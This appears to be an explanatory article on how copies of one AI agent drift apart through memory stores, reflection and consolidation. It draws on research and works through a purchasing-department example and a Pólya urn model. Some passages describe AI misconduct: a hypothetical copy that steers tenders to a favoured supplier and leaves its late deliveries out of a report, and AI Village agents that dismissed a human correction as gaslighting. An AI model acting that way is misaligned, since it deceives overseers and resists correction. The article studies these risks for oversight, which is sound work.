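# Persistent memory, continual learning and lasting divergence among copies of one AI model

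## What would it mean for copies of one AI model to drift apart?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading a task, taking an action such as searching a file or sending a message, reading the result and continuing. A company can start any number of agents from one model, and they all start out alike. But many agents now keep notes between sessions, and some rewrite their own instructions or go through further training on the job. After a few months, each copy works from its own record of what happened to it. Divergence is the growth of differences between such copies. It can be harmless, as when only one copy has learnt a customer's phone number, but it matters much more if the copies end up working towards different goals.

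### What two copies share, and where they can differ

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and every copy of the model starts with the same ones. The *context* is the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any open files. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how the model uses its weights and context to produce text. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers that also draw on the earlier text, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. A further step picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the calculation repeats.

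Write $\theta$ for the weights and $c$ for the context. The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $n$ tokens is then

$$P_\theta(y \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which copy does the calculation. Two copies with the same weights and the same context therefore have the same distribution of replies, although any two replies may differ, just as two throws of the same die may. For this reason, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, compare agents over repeated runs rather than comparing individual replies.

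On a real server, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even with random sampling switched off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines had a model always choose the likeliest token and asked it 1,000 times about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was rounding that varied with the number of other requests on the server, and once the researchers removed that dependence, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is another source of chance differences between replies, and it doesn't change the copy itself.

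An *instance*, or copy, is one running agent with its own context and possibly its own memory, rather than a particular machine. One conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, as Beckmann and Butlin note, and a single chip serves several conversations at once. An office agent carries information from Monday to Tuesday through its *memory store*, which is text or data that the software keeps between sessions and puts back into the context later. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many designs. The AI Village, a public project in which 27 agents work on shared goals, has a simple version. Each session opens with a prompt that includes the agent's memory file, and after 40 actions the agent decides what to add to the file, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

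Random sampling alone cannot create a lasting difference between two copies. An unusual sample changes one reply, but the next session starts from the same probabilities as before unless something has recorded the result. As long as the weights stay identical, a lasting difference must lie in stored text or in the surroundings where the copy acts, such as its inbox, its half-finished files, and the colleagues who have come to expect certain things of it. Otherwise, the weights themselves must have changed because one copy has gone through training that the other has not.

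*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) lists five layers where an agent can change: its original training, its later training in how to behave, its written self-description, its memory, and changes to its weights during use. Copies of one model share the two layers of training, so they can only differ in the other three. The list omits surroundings, but a copy with a blank memory will still act differently if it is surrounded by another copy's unfinished work. To find the source of a difference between two copies, one can give copy A either copy B's surroundings or B's memory and see which makes A behave like B. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which giving an agent another's memories shifted its behaviour about as much as giving it the other's assigned personality.

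### A ladder of four differences

Suppose a company runs copies A and B in its purchasing department. They can differ at any of four levels: facts, habits, working priorities and aims.

In the mildest form of drift, the copies know different facts. For example, copy A's notes might record that a supplier called Harlow makes late deliveries in August, while copy B has never dealt with Harlow. If the two place the same orders once that note is copied to B, they differed only in the facts they knew.

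Habits are ways of working that stay different after both copies have the same information. For example, A collects three quotes for every order, while B goes straight to the usual supplier. A habit is easy to mistake for a purpose. Psychologists tell them apart with *outcome devaluation*, a test that Schulz and Scheuber propose applying to AI agents. The experimenter makes an action's outcome worthless, then watches whether the action continues. An action chosen for its outcome stops, but a habit continues because a familiar cue triggers it. Suppose a manager tells A that a contract now fixes every term for printer paper, so further quotes can gain nothing. If A still collects three quotes for printer paper, it is acting out of habit.

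Copies with different working priorities make different choices when their assigned goals conflict. Suppose both copies have instructions to keep costs down and to get goods in on time. A will pay up to 200 euros to get an order a day sooner, while B will pay no more than 50. The evidence for this level of divergence is a series of matched orders in which only the price of speed varies, which shows the price at which each copy switches. Neither copy has acquired a goal of its own, and a ruling from the manager ("never more than 100") should bring their choices into line.

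Aims are the top rung. Suppose A steers orders to Harlow, words a tender so that Harlow qualifies, and leaves Harlow's late deliveries out of a quarterly report, though nobody told it to favor Harlow and B does nothing similar. A would then have a *local aim*, which is something one copy pursues across tasks without being told to and other copies do not. Evidence for such an aim would be that A finds a new route to the same end when the old one closes, and accepts a worse result on its assigned work to get there. Devaluation helps here too. If Harlow goes out of business, an aim of keeping it supplied with orders would no longer give A a reason to favor it, whereas a mere habit of typing Harlow's name into the order form might continue for weeks.

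More ordinary explanations should be considered first. A's notes may contain a false line saying that Harlow is the cheapest supplier, and if A's loyalty disappears once someone corrects the line, the case belongs on the bottom rung. A's own account of its motives is weak evidence, because a model that has just read months of notes by a buyer fond of Harlow will tend to answer as such a buyer would. Schulz and Scheuber found the same problem with an anxiety questionnaire. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading stories of trauma. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a *person* would score after such reading, and the models predicted both the direction and the size of the rise. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a model is in an anxious state or is just continuing the text plausibly. A copy's willingness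 to sacrifice performance on its assigned work is better evidence of an aim than anything it reports about itself.

### Four tests of entrenchment

A difference at any level can be shallow or *entrenched*, meaning that it persists after its cause has gone and despite attempts to correct it. Entrenchment needs to be tested separately from the kind of change, because a false belief can be hard to correct while a new aim might disappear when one line of memory is deleted.

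One test for drift is whether a change in a copy's behaviour outlasts its cause. Psychiatrists use this test to separate a drug-induced disorder from an independent one. Schulz and Scheuber turn it into a "fresh start", a new conversation with nothing carried over, not even a memory file. Only changed weights can pass that version. It is too strict for an office agent whose memory file comes back every morning, so the useful version keeps the file and removes the circumstances. Once the impatient customer has left or the shortage has ended, someone checks whether the copy's behaviour goes back to what it was. If it doesn't, the change passes, but that proves little on its own because memory stores are designed to keep records after events have ended.

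*Does it appear in unrelated tasks?* Beckmann and Butlin describe how further training on insecure computer code, which changed the models' weights, gave them a broadly "evil" character that also appeared in contexts unrelated to code. Stored text is harder to interpret, because notes in the context can affect everything the model writes. Tallam put 50 short technical questions and answers into the memory of one small model and then gave it unrelated security problems. Its average reply shrank from 1,580 characters to 575, which is a change of style rather than the spread of an aim.

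*Does the change withstand contrary evidence?* Agents in the AI Village once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting, and one agent later wrote in a history that they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Kozobarich reports this as a field observation without a control group, and the change was in a factual belief. Still, the agents received a correction that should have ended the story, and one of them instead recorded it as part of the story.

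*Does it survive an attempt to restore the starting state?* Tallam rewrote an agent's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let it gather memories under that description, and then put the original text back. On a scale of decisiveness the agent had gone from 2.0 to 7.0, and after the restoration it stood at 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

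The experiment was small (five tasks, with another model as judge), and the restoration was deliberately partial. If Tallam had cleared the memories too, the model's input would have been identical to the original, and no difference could have survived. For copies with unchanged weights, this last test is therefore informative only if someone restores just part of the stored text, or if the copy's actions have left lasting changes in its surroundings.

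### Drift, divergence and common drift

*Drift* is the movement of one copy away from where it started, and *divergence* is the growing gap between copies. *Common drift* is movement that all the copies share. Suppose A and B both begin by passing 20 of every 100 orders to a human for approval. Six months later their rates might stand in any of these ways:

| A now passes on | B now passes on | Drift of A | Drift of B | Common drift | Divergence |
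|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| 14 | 6 | −6 | −14 | −6 | 8 |

These figures have to be long-run rates. In a batch of 100 orders, the count for an unchanged copy with a true rate of 20 per cent has a standard deviation of about 4 orders, and the gap between two such copies has a standard deviation of nearly 6, so a gap of 8 could easily be chance. Over 2,500 orders each, a gap of 8 percentage points would be about seven standard deviations, too large to put down to chance.

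In the top row of the table, A and B agree perfectly, so comparing them will not show that both now ask for approval half as often as they used to. Only a third copy, saved on the first day and run on the same orders, can show that. Schulz and Scheuber use an untouched copy of this kind as their baseline, which no psychiatrist can have for a patient.

An organisation has a different reason to worry about each quantity. Once a copy has drifted, the safety tests that it passed before deployment describe an agent that no longer exists. Divergence means that the treatment a supplier or customer gets depends on which copy picks up the request, and if the divergence reaches aims, copies may start to work against each other. Common drift defeats the practice of having copies check one another's work. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, compares this to averaging many voltmeters from one factory: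 the random errors cancel and the calibration error stays. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' errors, a vote among $N$ copies is worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With $\rho = 0.2$, a hundred copies count for fewer than five. (Ferreira treats the formula as a cautious lower bound, since wrong answers to open questions often scatter and lose the vote.) The same arithmetic gives a reason to welcome some divergence: copies with different memories should make less similar mistakes. Ferreira also suggests that different memories alone could produce a stable division of labour, but offers this as a hypothesis.

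### Two starting positions

One view is that copies of a single model will keep working towards the same goals. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company whose managers are all copies of one AI chief executive, so that every decision follows a single vision and no employee works for anything except the firm's success. Specialised copies go out, learn, and merge what they have learnt back into the centre. The author gives only a 25 per cent chance that this is roughly right. The intuition behind it is reasonable, since identical weights carry identical dispositions and a few pages of notes seem minor compared with everything the model learnt in training.

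Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made a more guarded case about software copies of human brains. Copies of one saved mind would start with the same motives and loyalties, but Shulman allowed that different experiences might then change their values. His remedy was to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that no copy would have enough experience to diverge much from the others.

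*Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes the opposing view. It argues that when the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may also diverge, and that finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work. Short-lived copies avoid this problem, but what each has learnt at its own task may be hard to merge back into one mind, and a copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. The reply grants that workers copied from one intensely trained original would find it easier to agree on values. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much a copy needs to remember to be good at its job. An agent that answers one question and disappears loses nothing under Shulman's approach, but a purchasing agent could lose its memory of two years of dealings with suppliers, which is most of what makes it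 useful.

Even identical copies would not necessarily share goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that a copy's goals may be *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. If copies A and B are each told to get the best terms for their own department, they will compete for the same discount before either has any history.

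## How do AI agents record, retrieve and rewrite their own histories?

An agent with a memory acts, records what happened, and later reads some of its old records before acting again. In many designs, it also occasionally draws general conclusions from those records and stores them as new memories, a step called *reflection*. At any moment, the agent sees only a small selection of its past, much of it in its own words.

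### Generative Agents: a diary with a scoring rule

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built an early and influential version of this loop. They put 25 characters into a simulated town, Smallville. All the characters ran on copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each copy started from a different one-paragraph biography.

Everything a character perceives goes into its *memory stream*, a long list of short entries in plain English, each with the time of writing and the time of last use. The stream soon outgrows the context, and a summary of it is a poor substitute. When the researchers gave the model a summary of everything that had happened to Isabella, who works in a café, and asked what she was passionate about, it talked about event collaborations and cleanliness. So the software scores every entry against the current situation, and the highest-scoring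 entries that fit go into the context:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_1\cdot\text{recency}+\alpha_2\cdot\text{importance}+\alpha_3\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the entry was last retrieved, so it halves in about 138 hours. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives an entry when it is written, with brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. To measure relevance, the software converts the entry and the current situation into numerical vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 for the lowest entry to 1 for the highest. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

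Suppose copy A in the purchasing department uses this rule. It has three entries in its stream and has to choose a supplier for an August order.

| Entry | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow delivered a week late in August | 200 | 0.367 | 7 | 0.80 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| Harlow's manager thanked us for our patience | 24 | 0.887 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 2.03 |
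| Filed the weekly spending report | 2 | 0.990 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

If there is room for only one entry, A reads about the friendly manager and not about the late delivery. If the model had rated the thank-you 4 instead of 5, its score would have been 1.83 and the late delivery would have come first. Retrieving an entry also resets the time since it was last used. If the same question comes up an hour later, with nothing new in the stream, the thank-you scores 2.20 and the late delivery still scores 2.00, so a single retrieval has increased the thank-you's lead from 0.03 to 0.20.

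Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, for example after 31 events rated 5. In Smallville this happened two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 latest entries and proposes three high-level questions that could be answered from them. The software applies the retrieval rule to each question, and the model then draws up to five insights from the results, citing the entries that support each one. The software adds these insights to the stream and ranks them for retrieval alongside the other entries.

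Park and colleagues show the effect of reflections with Klaus, a student who was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research. The model had inferred one of the insights in his stream, that he is dedicated to his research, from entries about reading and writing. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so a character's view of itself may rest on conclusions several steps removed from actual events. The characters' most common errors in the study included failing to retrieve the right memory and embellishing what it contained.

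### What later designs added

Smallville's characters kept records of their experiences, and later agents also kept instructions for doing better next time. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes Reflexion as having three components. One attempts a task, a second scores the attempt, and a third writes a plain-language review that goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The review changes how the agent works without changing its weights. For example, a purchasing agent that had ordered paper the company already owned might write "check the warehouse before ordering".

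Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stored working programs instead of advice. Once it had a program for making a tool, it could run that program again instead of working out the steps anew. MemGPT gave the model commands for moving text between its context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between a computer's working memory and its disk. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* finds the same idea, that an agent should manage its own memory, in the memory files of today's coding agents.

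Newer systems combine these parts. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and refines its own prompt while it works. (A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.) Luo's *EpiCon* (2026) gives the job of remembering to two small models, each with 2 billion parameters, instead of the agent that does the work. One refines the notes between attempts at a problem, and the other sorts the lessons into a tree and retrieves them for new problems. In four set-ups, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with having no memory. A frozen copy of the lesson bank also helped other systems.

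These designs can lead copies to differ in their habits as well as in the facts they have stored. A diary entry mostly gives a copy a fact, but a post-mortem or a saved program gives it a way of working.

### Who writes, who reads and who can delete

By late 2026, memory is an ordinary product feature. AAIF's *Agent memory* points out that people use the word "memory" for saved conversations, instruction files, searchable document collections and stores shared by several agents, each of which fails in different ways. OpenAI's tools, for instance, can preserve the state of a conversation, while Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent) keep lasting information in files. These files have only the history and protection their owner gives them.

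Anthropic offers developers two main memory systems for its Claude models. The simpler one, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, lets Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one folder. The developer's software carries out each command, so the developer decides where the files are stored and which sessions can access them. Every session includes an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context may disappear at any moment, along with anything Claude has not written down. For projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends creating a progress log and a checklist in the first session, reading both at the start of each later session, and updating the log at the end.

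The second system is the *memory store* in Managed Agents, a service where Anthropic hosts the agents. i-SCOOP describes the store as a folder inside the agent's working environment, which Claude reads and writes with the same tools it uses for other files. A company can attach one store to many agents. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a company might make a company-wide store read-only and let agents write to a separate store for each user. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can roll back changes.

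Memory stores fill up with duplicates and contradictions, so they need *consolidation*, which means rewriting them to merge, shorten or correct their contents. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it launched in May and described it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores to find patterns. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) describes separate agents that read the session transcripts and propose improvements to the memory. The process writes a new store without changing the old one, and a developer can then attach the new store to future sessions or discard it.

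| | Who writes | Who can read | Earlier versions | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tool | The model | Any session that gets the folder from the developer's software | Only if the developer keeps them | The model can delete one file or a whole folder |
| Memory store | Agents with write access, and developers | Agents that have the store attached | A log of every change, with rollback | Deleting a store removes its memories and their versions |
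| Dreaming | A separate background process | Sessions that get the new store | The old store stays as it was | The developer can discard the new store |

The consumer Claude app has made a similar change. Until July 2026, it kept a daily summary of information about the user. Since then, according to MemOS, a company that sells memory software, it has kept separate entries in categories and updated them during conversations.

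Two copies of Claude may share one history or have separate ones, depending on how someone set up their memory folders. A copy with a private memory folder can erase part of its own past, leaving no record unless the developer has kept one. A memory store lets an auditor trace a strange belief to the session where it first appeared.

### What a good memory contains

An agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty and presents dreaming as a way to revisit the decision. The research covers experience that an agent carries from one session to the next in files. It excludes changes to the weights and anything the model learns within a single conversation, as 杨 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. It also excludes the summaries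 that let an overlong conversation continue.

The best-known result comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, where a player collects badges by beating opponents. Over 10,000 steps, the older model Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files. It recorded battles, items and conversations more or less indiscriminately, and many of the notes soon went out of date. Later, it spent much of its effort searching the files, and it finished with one badge. The newer Fable 5 saved only strategies, plans and rules of the game that it had tested. It won four badges with 9 files by 杨's count, or 10 according to *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026). A still newer model, Opus 5.5, finished the game.

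Fable 5 is also a much stronger model and would probably have played better with any set of notes, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from keeping fewer files. It does show that models can choose very different things to write down. In the same game, one model recorded nearly everything it came across, while the other wrote a short list of tested rules.

Other results in the study separate memory from general ability a little better. In one experiment that Lorica describes, more explicit instructions about memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules, and 杨 reports that forcing a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. On a series of database questions, Sonnet 4.6 responded to its wrong answers by writing down only guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to save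 rules it had checked, along with past answers and warnings about traps.

A guess in a memory file does more harm than a guess in conversation, because the agent treats it as a record in every later session. During one *Pokémon* run, Claude wrote down the wrong position for a building and kept following the note into the same trap. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original session log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. It then got past that part of the game. Claude could make this correction only because the system had kept the log as well as the notes.

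Dreaming can also arrange memories into a *wiki*, a set of linked pages organised by subject. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean account of the study, gives results for 25 questions about company documents. Opus 5 met 61 per cent of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, against 53 per cent with search alone. For questions about mergers, which required facts from several documents, Lorica reports 87 per cent with the wiki and search, against 73 per cent with search alone. The wiki made no clear difference on a task where one document usually held the answer. Dreaming can also promote a memory so that it loads at the start of every session. Promoted memories have to stay short because too much preloaded text makes a model worse at following its instructions.

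A memory can lose facts when several agents write to it instead of one. Lorica describes agents that updated a single table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote each other's work, so that only 41 of 57 required facts survived. All 57 survived when each contract had its own page and the terms were copied word for word.

### Continual-ARC: notes that never reach the agent

The cleanest way to test whether an agent benefits from its memory is to wipe the memory and see what changes. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, built a benchmark around this comparison using ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. An agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, with breaks in between and a new grid every time, so an agent gains a lot from remembering the rule but can't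 reuse an old answer.

Each wrong answer costs the agent one point, and so does each worked example that it asks for. A failure costs the full budget of 16. After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it 100 new puzzles built on the same rules. They compare its average spending $U$ with the average spending $U_0$ of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

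$$S=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

If the wiped agent spends 8 points per puzzle and the agent with a memory spends 6, then $S=0.25$. $S$ would be 0 if the memory made no difference, and 1 if the agent with a memory answered every puzzle without spending any points.

Lenton and colleagues told the agents at the start of every session that puzzles would recur, but most harnesses in their standard form still saved nothing measurable. A harness called prime-agent scored −0.01 with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.25 over three runs with the more capable GLM-5.3 Flash. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that stored the worked examples and showed them again for free, without trying to state the rule. GLM scored 0.44 with this program.

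GLM's notes were not the problem. It had written down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness displayed only six memory entries per session and picked them before it was known which puzzle was coming. The right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns, or about one time in four. With a different model, GPT-6 Luna, the researchers found other breaks in the loop:

- prime-agent carried an entry into later sessions only if the model marked it as global, and the model never did.
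- A harness called hermes-agent loaded its saved skills every time, but they held general advice that did not reduce spending.
- OpenClaw never promoted a single memory to its lasting store.

Asking the agents to save generously helped prime-agent with GPT-6 Luna, which reached 0.42, but made no measurable difference to the other two harnesses. The agents did much better when the researchers told them to write a program for each puzzle type, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it. With these instructions, GLM reached 0.74 and the three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna reached 0.62 to 0.72. But on 100 puzzles with rules the agents had never seen, no memory-based agent improved measurably, although an agent whose weights the researchers had trained did.

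Most of these runs used small models on the easiest puzzles, and prime-agent's Python skills failed to load, so better systems may do better. Even so, the result is evidence that two copies can have very different memory stores and still behave almost identically if the differing entries never enter the context. Comparing their files would overstate their divergence, because their behavior depends on the text each copy reads when it acts.

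### Where the research effort goes

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, including permissions, passwords and unfinished commitments as well as memories. It follows each piece of stored information through a life cycle in which an agent writes, checks, organises, retrieves and acts on it, and in which it may later be updated, deleted, audited or rolled back. The researchers chose and coded the works themselves, and they do not present the survey as a full census. They found far more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or giving it up, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability.

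Deletion is hard because conclusions drawn from a memory can outlast it. Suppose A's memory holds a false report that Harlow cheated a customer, and a later reflection that Harlow is untrustworthy. Removing the report leaves the reflection in place. Smallville's reflections cited the entries behind them, so an engineer could trace the reflection and remove it too. If a consolidation step had blended the report into a summary of twenty suppliers, there might be no link left to follow. Ding and colleagues also warn that an old summary can displace newer evidence simply because it scores higher in retrieval. An organisation that wants to correct a copy that has drifted needs the operations that researchers have studied least.

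### Where two copies can start to differ

The whole loop fits into three short steps. Let $m_t$ be a copy's memory store at the start of session $t$, and $x_t$ the task it receives, together with its surroundings. The software builds a context $c_t$ from these, the model produces a reply $y_t$, and a writing step turns the old store into a new one:

$$c_t=R(m_t,x_t),\qquad y_t\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=W(m_t,x_t,y_t)$$

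Here $R$ stands for retrieval, and $W$ covers note-taking, reflection and consolidation. Copies A and B start with the same $\theta$ and $m_0$.

Tasks are the most obvious source of difference. If A gets the request that goes to Harlow and B gets the one for office chairs, their records differ from the first day, even if the model behaves reliably. In a purchasing department, tasks would probably account for most of the early difference between the copies, and much of that difference would be in the facts they hold.

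*Sampling* can make the copies diverge even when their tasks match. A happens to phone Harlow about a late order while B sends an email, and only A hears that the warehouse has flooded. Even a trivial difference in wording or method can therefore give the two copies different information.

*What gets saved* depends on a judgement the model makes afresh in each session. Suppose each of two copies independently has a 90 per cent chance of recording a given kind of incident. The chance that both record it or both leave it out is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. After ten such incidents, the chance that they have saved exactly the same ones is $0.82^{10}$, or about 14 per cent. Harness settings can make a single decision matter more. In prime-agent, whether any later session sees a lesson depends on one decision about marking it as global.

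The wording of a note matters because later sessions usually see only the note, not the event it describes. After one late delivery, the same session could naturally write either "Harlow was late in August because of a flood" or "Harlow is unreliable in August." The first describes a past incident, but the second is a general rule, and a copy that reads it next summer will act on it.

Whether *retrieval* can start a difference between copies depends on the design. The Smallville formula selects the same entries when the stores and situations are identical, so it cannot start a difference by itself, but it can enlarge one. This happened with the thank-you from Harlow's manager, when a single point of importance decided which entry A read. When the model chooses which files to open, as with Claude's memory tool, that choice is another random draw, so two copies with the same files may read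 different parts of their shared history.

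## Why might small differences between copies grow and persist?

A small chance difference between two copies can grow when each choice leaves a record that makes the same choice more likely next time. Suppose copies A and B in the purchasing department each have a late order to chase. A phones the supplier, gets an answer and notes that phoning worked. When another order is late, the software retrieves the note, and A phones again and saves a second note in favour of phoning. B happened to email the first time, and its notes build up in favour of email in the same way. After a year, each copy has a long record of success with its own method, but neither has compared the two.

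### Do agents repeat what their memories show?

The loop works only if agents tend to do what their retrieved records show. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that stored past tasks with their own answers. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, which the researchers call *experience-following*.

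Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so some of that resemblance would appear without any copying. A further test with the driving agent gives better evidence of copying. Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored answers with the correct ones, and the agent immediately did better, so it had been repeating some of its old errors. When it stored every answer it gave, the gap between the two versions widened during the run, because answers based on faulty records were stored as new records.

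The researchers also compared four rules for adding to the memory. Each agent started from the same memory under every rule, and all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
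| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that pass a check against the correct one | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On patient records, the same model with the same starting memory ended up three times as accurate under the strictest rule for storing new memories as when it kept everything. On network attacks, the rule made little difference. Because the comparison is between different rules, it shows how much memory can change an agent's performance, but not how much two copies following the same rule would diverge by chance.

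An error can last longer in a general rule than in a single record. An agent may follow a mistaken rule, record what it did, and later draw the same rule from those records, even if someone has since deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. Over ten rounds of practice, they compared agents that kept the guidance they wrote for themselves with agents that discarded it after one task. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept it. The difference was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 92.7 per cent when it kept it.

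These results show that stored conclusions can do harm, but the evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier rules and later ones, which are consistent with error reproduction but do not prove it. Errors could also persist despite their remedy, because an agent that discards its guidance still keeps records of actions that the guidance influenced.

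### How rewriting can intensify a preference

Records can also change when an agent summarises them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give a hypothetical example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite of the memory drops the word "mild", and a later one says that the user loves very spicy food. The agent then recommends wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. They describe a similar problem in which an agent stores a clumsy workaround for a simple task and never looks for a better method.

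In the purchasing department, repeated consolidation might turn "Harlow was helpful about the August delay" into "Harlow is a helpful supplier" and then "prefer Harlow where possible", even without new dealings with Harlow. If B's notes contained an equally mild remark about another supplier, the same process would push the two copies toward different suppliers. If both copies had started with the remark about Harlow, they would have drifted together instead of diverging.

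### A worked example: the Pólya urn

Probability theory has a standard model of this kind of reinforcement, called the *Pólya urn*. An urn starts with $a$ red balls and $b$ blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. For a purchasing agent, a red ball means phoning about a late order, a blue ball means sending an email, and each added ball is a new record. If a copy has phoned about $k$ of its first $n$ late orders, the probability that it phones about the next one is

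$$P(\text{phone})=\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The starting balls stand for the dispositions that all copies share through their weights. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ gives the initial preference, and the sum $a+b$ is the number of records needed to match the weights' influence.

Take $a=b=1$, so that the weights have no preference and only a weak hold. A copy phones the first time with probability 1/2. If it does, it phones the second time with probability 2/3, and after two calls the probability is 3/4. The sequence phone, phone, email has probability

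$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac14=\frac1{12}$$

and the sequence phone, email, phone has probability $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac24$, which is also 1/12. The order makes no difference. Any particular sequence with $k$ calls and $n-k$ emails has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

$$P(k\text{ calls in }n\text{ orders})=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

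After 100 late orders, a copy is equally likely to have phoned any number of times from 0 to 100. As records accumulate, each new one changes the share of calls less, so the share settles at a level that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

To find the average gap between two copies, suppose that A's long-run share is $x$. The average distance from $x$ to a second random point between 0 and 1 is $\frac12\left(x^2+(1-x)^2\right)$. Averaging this over all values of $x$ gives

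$$\int_0^1 \frac{x^2+(1-x)^2}{2}\,dx=\frac13$$

Two copies with identical weights would therefore end up, on average, 33 percentage points apart in how often they phone. Half of this gap comes from the first late order each copy handles. After $n$ late orders each, the average difference between their probabilities of phoning is $n/(3(n+1))$, which is 0.17 after one order, 0.30 after ten and 0.33 after a hundred. Across many copies, the average share of calls stays at one half, so a manager who watched only the department's total would see no change.

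The gap between copies is much smaller when the weights influence behavior more strongly. For equal $a$ and $b$, the long-run share follows a beta distribution with a mean of one half and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4(2a+1)}$.

| $a=b$ | Records needed to match the weights | Standard deviation of long-run share | Average gap between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
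| 50 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.056 |

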